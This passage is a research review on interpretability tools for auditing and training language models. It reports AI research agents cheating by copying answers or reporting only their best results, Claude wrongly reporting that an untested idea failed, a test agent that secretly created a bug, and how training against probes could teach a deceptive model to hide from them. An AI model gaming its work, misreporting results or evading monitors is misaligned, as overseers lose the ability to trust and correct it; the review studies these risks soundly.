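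The claims in the system cards also tend to be about what a model believed, whereas CHIVE tests what caused its behaviour. The two are related, because a reading that suggests a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for detecting internal states, but recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive evidence.

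### Why the results differ

White-box tools are probably better at finding planted faults than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. In the model trained to play Taboo, the secret word may be active even when nothing in the conversation suggests it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a natural fault is often already in the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma, so a reading that mentions it adds little. This could explain why tools that helped in auditing games didn't help in CHIVE.

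The tasks also differ in how much the investigator knows at the start, so a noisy reading can help in AuditBench but be useless in CHIVE. The AuditBench agent doesn't know which behaviour it is looking for, so even a vague reference to AI regulation rules out most of the possibilities. The CHIVE predictor knows both the behaviour and the suspected cause, and only has to decide whether the suspicion is right.

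People who defend NLAs often argue similarly that NLAs are best at suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of this when the behaviour is already known. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, without the causes, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which both predate the paper, and asked for five possible explanations. For each behaviour, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts.

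This comparison may somewhat favor guessing, since the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to check first. But guesses take less work than an NLA, so an auditor should probably collect some first.

Access to training data explains some of the remaining differences. Success in the 2025 game depended on finding the right documents, and the NLA's advantage was clearest when agents had no data to search. Developers have their own data, but a fault may come from a few examples among billions, or from no particular examples at all. White-box tools would be most valuable in those cases, which are also the hardest to test fairly.

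### What is known about human users

There is much less evidence about people than about agents. The 2025 game had only four teams, all made up of researchers. Studies of non-experts have measured what participants learned, not whether they could find a fault.

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested 605 people, each on one of four AI topics, before and after an interactive tutorial, a static version of it or no tutorial. The interactive tutorials improved scores on fairness, diversity and the assumptions built into datasets. The one on language models let people hide a word in a sentence and see how the model would fill the gap. Scores on that topic fell in all three groups, including the one with no tutorial, so the second set of questions may have been harder. Across all topics, the interactive tutorials weren't significantly better than the static ones.

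*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that lets non-experts intervene in a large model. The page shows logit-lens readings in a grid, with one row per token and one column per layer. The user can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, which copies the activation. Dragging a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

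In a study with 61 non-experts, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, which shows how a transformer is built. The PatchLens group answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and the other group 8.66. The difference could be due to chance, but the study rules out any substantial advantage for PatchLens on this test. PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding, and 21 of them wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. They also rated their own understanding slightly higher, despite their lower scores.

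Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens through a programming notebook. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers. The model's final prediction was presumably "copilot". But the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion, and others asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed.

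Experts can misread such results too. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research on other kinds of explanation tool, in which machine-learning practitioners trusted the outputs too much and applied them to questions the methods couldn't answer.

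## What happens when readings are fed back into training?

Fixing a fault in a model often means training it again. Readings of the model's internals can enter this training in three ways. A person can use a reading to find the faulty data and repair it. Developers can make the reading part of the training signal, so that the model changes directly in response to it. AI agents can also run the tools and improve both the tools and the models. Most of the controversy is about using readings in the training signal, because a model trained to produce good readings may learn to do so without behaving any better.

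### Repairing the data

Readings helped Anthropic's researchers find the training examples that probably made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, and a developer can delete or rewrite such examples. Goodfire tries to catch them before training starts, using a method called Predictive Data Debugging. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the method in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A researcher runs the planned training texts through the model, looks for active features unrelated to the purpose of the training, and traces them back to particular texts.

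Balsam thinks later training mostly makes existing behaviour more or less likely, so the concepts a text activates are a good guide to what training on it will reinforce. Goodfire compared removing the suspect texts with discouraging the unwanted behaviour through the reward, and found that both had roughly the same benefits and side effects.

Finding the cause of a fault doesn't always show how to repair it. When asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight, language models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced this to a single neuron that responds to the number of drinks, but too weakly. Turning the neuron up fixed the answer without side effects. Balsam still calls steering "cheating", because it proves that the neuron matters but doesn't produce a model whose neuron works properly.

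Repairing training data in response to readings selects only weakly for faults that the readings miss. A developer who kept changing the data until the readings looked clean would select for such faults once per training run, whereas a reward based on the readings does so thousands of times in a single run.

### Rewarding a model through its own features

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can easily check answers, as in mathematics and programming. Rewarding a model for getting a biography right is much harder, because someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights, to correct its own false statements, and called the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

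They first had Gemma write about 84,000 long answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 65 factual claims per answer, checked them with web searches and marked 23% as unsupported. Gemma then tried to put these claims right, and Gemini graded the attempts. The team used the labels to train four probes, which work in sequence:

1. A probe finds the tokens that make up each factual claim.
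2. Another probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, Gemma receives a separate prompt and has to keep the claim, correct it or withdraw it. In one answer, the trained model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected this to seven.
4. A reward probe estimates how likely a correction is to have worked. Withdrawals have their own reward probe.

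The reward combines this estimate with two scores from the original Gemma, which keep the model from earning rewards with garbled or irrelevant text:

reward = readability × relevance × estimated probability of success

The reward probes make mistakes. In the paper's examples, one successful correction received 0.941, but a failed one still received 0.785.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text that the model in training has written. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore can't affect the reward unless they also change what it writes.

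### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in false claims on 999 test questions. The detailed results, averaged over three runs, show how the reduction builds up:

| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
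| The same, after counting what the corrections fixed or got wrong | 7.4 | 58% |

By itself, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. The rest of the 58% reduction requires the probes to keep running after training, and most of it arises because the model makes fewer false claims once its answer contains a few corrections. Reaching 58% also requires writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose between them, although a single version achieves almost 57%. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model makes about 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for less than half of the improvement.

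Many false claims still get through. The probes caught 56% of them, and of these the trained model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%. A withdrawal counts as a success, though the reader learns only that the claim is doubtful. The trained model also gives up true claims too often. Before training, it kept 29–44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, but afterwards it kept almost none, presumably because the reward probes score only corrections and withdrawals.

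In about 3% of answers, a bad correction derailed the rest. In one about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could improve the result without making the answers more accurate. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

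Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Using Gemini with web searches instead would have cost at least $344,064 (300 steps × 32,768 attempts × 3.5 cents), or about 90 times as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, says that the same money would have paid for Gemini's rewards for only three to five steps. But the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. At 3.5 cents each, the roughly 1.7 million search requests behind those labels would have cost nearly $60,000. A developer pays this only once, so the saving grows if the same probes are used in several training runs.

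The training seems to have done little damage elsewhere. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model's answers contained as many claims as before, so they hadn't become vaguer, and Gemini chose them 50.9% of the time. However, the original model scored only 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in these tests, whereas its developers report 83.8. The test set-up evidently understated Gemma's ability and could have missed some harm.

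Gemma's activations also seem to contain better information about its mistakes than Gemma can express. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 versions of each correction. When they used the probes to choose among the versions, 34% of the detected false claims were corrected or withdrawn, compared with 22% when Gemma scored the versions itself. In an earlier experiment, training on Gemma's own scores had made it hallucinate more. Goodfire suggests that a model may fail to use information it has because people also ask it to write fiction, so it can be unclear whether they want the truth.

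### Choosing what a model learns from a text

A reward applies to a whole piece of text, so it may teach a model several things at once. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Thomas McGrath proposes splitting each training update into labelled parts and choosing which to keep. Goodfire calls this intentional design.

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics, but it also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire computes the gradient g at each token, which describes how small changes to the residual stream would affect the training loss. It then scores every feature of an SAE:

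score of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength at the token and dᵢ is its direction. Suppose the text has only one token. If a mathematics feature has a strength of 2 and dᵢ · g is 0.3, its score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If a pirate feature has a strength of 3 and dᵢ · g is 0.4, its score is 1.2, so the update affects pirate talk more than mathematics. With the features' labels, these scores become a readable list of what the model would learn from the text. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

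A user could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and a program would find the matching labels and block those parts of the update. McGrath also imagines a language model that makes such choices for every training text, following a written constitution.

The obvious way to block a part is to delete its direction d, with length 1, from the gradient:

g_new = g − (g · d)d

Deleting the d component of every gradient fails because the training text is still full of pirate talk, so predicting it still lowers the model's loss. If d is (1, 0), the deletion removes the first number of every gradient but not the second. Later layers can learn to produce pirate words from the second number, and after enough training the model talks like a pirate without using d.

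McGrath writes that other algorithms avoid this and names several published methods that inspired Goodfire's. In one of them, preventative steering, developers add the unwanted direction to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. The added direction already makes the model more likely to talk like a pirate, so the training text does little to teach it the habit.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a way to predict when an intervention will keep working. Training usually favors the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on the data only by circumventing the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. But if the model can also do well by learning something acceptable, the intervention only has to make the unwanted behavior harder to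 learn than the acceptable one.

A model trained on pirate texts has to learn pirate talk, because nothing else predicts them. But a model trained on insecure code can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so developers have a better chance of preventing the broader change. According to the essay, removing unwanted concepts during this kind of training worked to some extent in one experiment.

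According to McGrath, Goodfire's current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours, but the essay gives no measurements. Intentional design also relies on the labels. If a text teaches something that no SAE feature represents, that lesson won't appear on the list, so nobody can choose to block it.

### Training what a model would say if asked

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, describes a method that uses no readings as rewards. The lens finds directions that dispose a model to say particular words. If the model also reasons with these directions, then teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this with counterfactual reflection training on Claude Haiku 4.5:

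1. They had the model start 10,000 tasks and cut each transcript off at a random turn. In some, it had already done something wrong or was about to have the chance.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote an answer with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in front of it.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the same answer without them. Only the answer counted towards the training loss, not the model's actions before it.

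Neither test included a request to reflect. In one, Haiku had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one by editing the code. In the other, the system prompt gave Haiku a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers repeated both tests after removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection.

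| Test | Untrained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readings. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had trained the model to say such words in similar situations, and the lens detects a disposition to say words. The removal experiment is better evidence. On the invented bug, removal reversed most of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged. On the other test, removal made the untrained model worse too, so some of the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may be unrelated to the training.

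These are large improvements from training that never demonstrated the desired behaviour. It would be useful to compare them with ordinary training on honest answers to the same transcripts. Training a model to talk about honesty also makes "honestly" in its readings weaker evidence of honest behaviour, even though the lens played no part in the reward.

### Does training on a reading spoil it?

Critics of training on readings think it destroys the best way to tell whether a model has really improved. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train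 only on a model's output, because they need the readings to detect misbehaviour.

Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers. A probe reads the first as a sign of deception, and training penalises the model by that amount. A deceptive model with the activation (4, 0) receives a penalty of 4. If it stops deceiving, the activation becomes (0, 0). If it keeps deceiving but learns to carry the same information in the second number, the activation becomes (0, 4). The penalty is zero either way, so training will favour whichever change is easier to make. In the second case, the developer has a deceptive model that the probe no longer detects.

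Models have learned to evade the detectors used to train them in some experiments but not in others, as Balsam acknowledges in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

A comment on the Google DeepMind essay explains why internals might deserve more protection than behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still look for hidden faults in the model's written reasoning and then in its activations, but those who train on the activations have nothing further back to check. If the bad readings disappear, they can't tell whether the fault is gone or hidden.

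Goodfire's main reply is that a model can't corrupt readings taken from a frozen copy, and the hallucination experiment supports this. Corrections selected using the reward probes were equally good whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. The probe for false claims detected 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, so training hadn't made the falsehoods harder to detect.

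This is encouraging, but hallucination is an easy case. Gemma gains nothing by hiding a false claim, whereas a model pursuing a secret goal might. Freezing the copy also prevents only one kind of cheating, because the model can still learn to write text that the copy wrongly treats as a good correction. A frozen model with a probe on top is very similar to an ordinary reward model, and trained models often exploit errors in reward models. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change their result.

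Some developers might keep retraining the probe as the model changes. This could make the reward more accurate, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* warns that it might gradually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stayed fixed during training, researchers could probably train a new one that works. The essay presents both claims as guesses to be tested, and argues for studying the risks rather than forbidding the research. It also questions how much would be lost if probes stopped working, since no existing lie detector is good enough to trust.

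McGrath suggests using tools that need few resources, such as SAEs, during training and keeping more resource-intensive ones, such as activation oracles and research agents, for a thorough check before release. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) similarly argues that the real danger is training on every reliable method until none is left for checking.

The idea is sensible but untested, as McGrath admits. Tools that share assumptions about how models represent concepts may also miss the same things, so a model that learned to evade an SAE might evade the others without further training. Activation oracles are also still unreliable, and keeping them out of training doesn't fix that. A convincing experiment would plant a known fault in a model, train the model against one tool until that tool no longer detected the fault, and then check whether a different tool still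 could.

Byrnes agrees with the objection for language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any bad thought. The essay's defence of training on readings applies to systems designed more like brains. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change what they believe, so it doesn't create pressure to corrupt the beliefs the reading depends on.

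About a week after publishing this argument, Byrnes weakened it, conceding that if such a system happened to find a form of deception that the reading missed, the reward would still encourage the system to repeat it. Byrnes adds that human sympathy is not reliably kind in practice. The argument is coherent, but nobody has shown that language models keep beliefs and desires in separate weights, so it offers little support for training them on readings today. The frozen copy resembles part of Byrnes's design, because the reward can't change the activations that the probe reads. It has the same weakness, since training would reinforce any misleading text that the probe happened to miss.

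### Agents that run the tools

Much interpretability research consists of small experiments that produce clear numbers, which suits AI agents well. In an early example from Goodfire's *You and your research agent*, an agent given a short task description steered the image generator FLUX using the difference between FLUX's activations for smiling and frowning faces.

Goodfire later turned its in-house research system into a product called Silico, and in July 2026 it announced a private beta along with a reproduction of its feature-reward method. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico's agent, the "model neuroscientist", which plans and runs experiments, reports the results and learns over time. Users can trace its conclusions to the supporting evidence. The agent runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with instructions written by Goodfire's researchers.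 Balsam says a $1,000 monthly subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week.

One user's model became stuck on a single opening token during training. Editing the weights restored some variety to its answers without a new training run. At a one-day event, Goodfire's staff used Silico to remove half the weights from some models with no loss of performance. These are the company's own successes, however, and they don't show how often the agent is wrong or whether a general coding agent would have done as well.

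An agent could also act for people who know nothing about interpretability. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 Oxford research agenda by Barez, describes a hypothetical family doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis. The system explains that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor replies that this assumption is wrong for patients from a particular group. The agent then looks for the features or weights responsible, compares several ways of changing them, makes the safest change permanent and checks for side effects.

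Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice mistakes, which is a better standard than whether the expert finds it convincing. But the system is only a proposal, and neither of its main steps is solved. Current tools are poor at explaining what caused an answer, and permanent edits often fail or damage other knowledge as they accumulate.

The expert can also be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the agenda treats this as an overreaction and says the system should steer the model towards jet lag. Those symptoms after a flight can also mean a blood clot in the lung, so making that correction permanent could harm later patients.

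### Can an agent improve the tools themselves?

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight with instructions to design a better SAE. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Chanin used artificial activations made from about 16,000 known features. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if SAE features are active when the matching concepts are present and inactive when they are absent.

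The best existing design scored 0.88. By morning Claude had reached 0.95, and after another day with some hints it reached 0.97, as high as a probe trained on the correct answers. Chanin had suggested some of the changes or already had them in the project's code, but Claude found one of the most interesting in a paper from 2010. An ordinary SAE reads the activation x once. In Claude's version, the SAE also looks at what its first reconstruction x̂ has missed, and uses this to correct the features' scores:

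new scores = old scores + 0.3 × encoder(x − x̂)

The SAE then chooses its strongest features again. With more than three rounds of correction, it reconstructed the activations better but matched the true concepts less well. Chanin could see this only because the true concepts were known. An agent working on a real model might have kept the extra rounds because they improved reconstruction.

The success has not yet carried over to language models, where the new encoder failed at the setting that had worked best on artificial data. With smaller corrections, Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost over $1,000. Chanin suspects that Claude partly adapted the SAE to the quirks of one artificial dataset. Readers of the post warned that an agent trying many ideas against the same test will find some that score well by luck.

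Claude also drew conclusions too quickly. In one experiment, a programming error kept it from testing its idea at all, but it confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the error only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

Agents can also help with the checking. Lin and colleagues describe a program that lets a coding agent repeat a published interpretability study on a new model and submit the results for review. Its creator first used it to draft a replication, across six open models, of Anthropic's research on emotion concepts.

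Some agents cheat, however. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes agents that tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic had earlier learned that Claude could copy the correct answers from a remote server or report only its best results. The company thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

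## Does control over the tools decide who gains an advantage?

Much of the evidence about these tools comes from companies that sell AI models or the tools themselves and expect to profit from interpretability. Some people also want governments to treat interpretability as a strategic asset. Whether better tools give anyone an advantage depends on who is competing and over what. Developers compete with one another for customers, and they disagree with outside auditors about who may check their models. States compete for the lead in AI. Knowledge that makes models safer might also help someone build dangerous ones sooner.

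### Selling explanations and repairs

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would be "trying to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. In mortgage lending, for example, the law requires explanations, which rules out models that nobody can explain. Amodei made the statement partly to push OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on this research, and told competitors who disliked the idea of an Anthropic advantage to invest in interpretability too.

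A lender needs an explanation that identifies the real cause of a decision, because a lender that gives applicants the wrong reason is hardly better off than one that gives none. Current tools are weak at finding that cause. In the CHIVE tests, readings of a model's activations didn't help predict which changes to a prompt would change its behaviour.

Repairing models may be a bigger business than explaining them. Goodfire, the best-funded specialist, raised $7 million in August 2024, according to the investment analysts Contrary Research. Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

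Nine months later, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for about four times as much. OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that single neurons are mostly readable (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

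Goodfire's published prices don't explain these sums. In 2025 its tool Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and $1.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, and each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000. The later subscription to Silico costs $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Investors are presumably betting on large private contracts or much better tools.

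Few gains from these tools have been measured. Contrary Research says Ember's early users reported benefits such as higher scores on safety benchmarks and faster audits for personal data, but it gives no figures. Goodfire's best-documented result, the fall in Gemma's false claims, comes from one fairly small model. Simple steering usually did worse than a well-written prompt, which costs almost nothing.

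Even a real gain might not last, because methods spread quickly. A Google DeepMind researcher replicated some of the Jacobian lens findings in the same year that Anthropic published them, and an independent researcher developed something very close to an NLA without Anthropic's help. Goodfire's rival Tilde released a tool for applying SAEs one week before Goodfire launched Ember. Competitors can also hire the same experts. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI.

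A developer can train an SAE or NLA on its own best model, which outsiders can't do. But every large developer can do this for its own models, so none gains a lasting lead over the others unless it is much better at it or keeps an important method secret. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire suggests that skilled people may be the scarce resource. A convincing test of the commercial claim would give two teams the same model and budget, let only one use the model's internals, and have customers compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

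### Who can check a developer's account?

A developer that keeps its weights private also has a lot of control over what others learn about them. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller argues that the people with the deepest access to AI models often have the strongest reason to show that the models are understandable and safe to trust.

Moller argues that companies bias their research through the questions they ask, the findings they emphasise and how they present them, but doesn't accuse them of making up results. One example is Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survives ordinary safety training. Anthropic first showed that testing such models from outside was not enough, and later built probes that detected the behaviour from the models' internals. Moller accepts that research programmes often develop this way. But if the worst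 faults can't be detected from outside, the people who can inspect the internals become indispensable, and for a closed model those people mostly work for the company that sells it.

The argument fits the present situation fairly well, since nobody outside Anthropic can check what an NLA finds in Claude. But Anthropic has published unflattering results, including how rarely its NLAs get names and details right. Auditors without access to the internals may also be missing less than Moller suggests. In AuditBench, the tools that helped most needed only a model's inputs and outputs, though this could change if white-box tools improve.

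Developers can reasonably restrict access. Someone who obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from the training data and methods. The question is how much outsiders can see without creating these risks.

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Later that month OpenAI published principles for such work, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports a company's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is managing a particular risk adequately. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

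In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
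| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, a handful of models |

Of the four reviews, Goodfire's is the one that focuses on the model's internals, and its findings go first to the company being assessed. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. So the tools that Moller worries about are going mainly to the least independent reviewer.

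According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, reads the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one such model. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control and will list the access requests that OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo's agreement has a similar safeguard. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

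Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

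These terms are still clearly better than having only the developer's own report, because readers will know roughly what OpenAI withheld. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most serious limit, because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and the public might never learn about a fault in one.

Outsiders can do much more when a developer publishes its training data and methods as well as the model's weights. The nonprofit institute Ai2 does this for its language models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test repairs without losing the broader benefits of the training. Companies that sell access to closed models are unlikely to go this far. A less demanding option is to let outsiders run experiments remotely, as NDIF does.

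Governments could also require some disclosure. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to make companies inspect their models' internals, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He instead favoured making them disclose how they use interpretability in testing. This would help outsiders compare companies' practices but wouldn't let them check the findings.

A developer could test how much control over the internals matters by giving two outside teams the same model and letting only one of them look inside. If that team found important faults that the other team missed and the developer hadn't reported, Moller's argument would be much stronger.

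### Buying time with a national lead

Amodei also connects interpretability to competition between the United States and China. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to take five to ten years to become a reliable way of diagnosing faults in advanced models, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and developers could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If both countries reached that level of AI at the same time, Amodei thought, neither would slow down.

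In this argument, the national lead comes from chips, not interpretability. Interpretability research is one way to use the time the lead provides. The argument therefore depends on the lead being long enough and on someone using it to slow down.

The first condition looks doubtful. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one in early December 2026, far less than one or two years. This is only a rough measure of the gap between the countries, since American companies may have stronger unreleased models, and the gap might have been even smaller without export controls. The second condition is no easier to meet, because American developers also compete with one another, and a company that pauses to study its model may lose customers to a domestic rival.

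A policy memo in which the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, makes the case for public support relies on a different mechanism. Military and government users won't adopt systems they consider unpredictable, so the country that understands its models best will be able to use them in more high-stakes roles. The memo has three recommendations:

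- The government should make interpretability a strategic research priority and fund it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools.
- Federal agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security weaknesses and study how to fix them.
- Agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI, for example by counting a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

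The third recommendation requires a way to rank models by how interpretable they are, and the memo says none exists. Several of the hoped-for benefits are also a long way off. For example, the memo suggests that interpretability could help update outdated facts in a model without harming the rest of the model, but the best editing methods still break down after a few thousand changes.

Public funding is easier to justify for research that companies have little reason to pay for, such as shared standards and tests that compare tools fairly. Such research may not favour one country, because Chinese researchers can use any methods that American researchers publish. A country could gain a lasting advantage only by using the methods better, or by keeping them secret and giving up the help of outside researchers.

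The tools have spread across borders. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for its own Qwen models, and Neuronpedia now draws some attribution graphs with a method from Fudan University in China. Much American research also uses Chinese models, because they are among the best whose weights anyone can download. Qwen-Scope is good evidence that no single country controls the basic methods, but we can infer little from it about who is ahead on the most capable models, since neither American nor Chinese companies publish all their internal work.

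Better evidence for the memo's argument would be a case where an agency rejected an AI system because nobody understood it, then adopted it after interpretability research resolved the agency's specific doubt.

### Does understanding a model help people build stronger ones?

Editing can correct errors in open-weight models, but it can also remove their safeguards. Researchers have argued more about an indirect danger, that understanding how models work will speed up AI development in general and leave less time to make it safe.

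Nate Soares described this worry in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supports the research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to making models much more capable, but expected that if the field succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would first find serious improvements in capability. Researchers would need to stop publishing before they reached that point. Soares proposed that they instead form a network across organisations, share their findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI.

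*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives a real example, a language model design from December 2022 called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. H3 replaces most of the attention with components that keep a running summary of the text, and the computation they need grows only slightly faster than the text's length.

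The connection with interpretability is the induction head, a type of attention head that Anthropic had studied. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next, so if "Aunt Sally" has already appeared in a text, it helps the model follow a second "Aunt" with "Sally". H3's designers wanted their model to do well on a similar task, recalling what followed a given token, and used Anthropic's research to sketch how two layers of attention could solve it. Hyena's designers later built on H3 and also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers.

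The case study concludes that probably neither design will speed up AI much, but the example makes the general worry more credible. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied that designers had credited interpretability for ideas before, and that none of those ideas had contributed to the best models as far as Chan knew. Chan didn't find this very reassuring. So few ideas of any kind end up in the best models that a short record of failures is weak evidence, and a single success could have a large effect.

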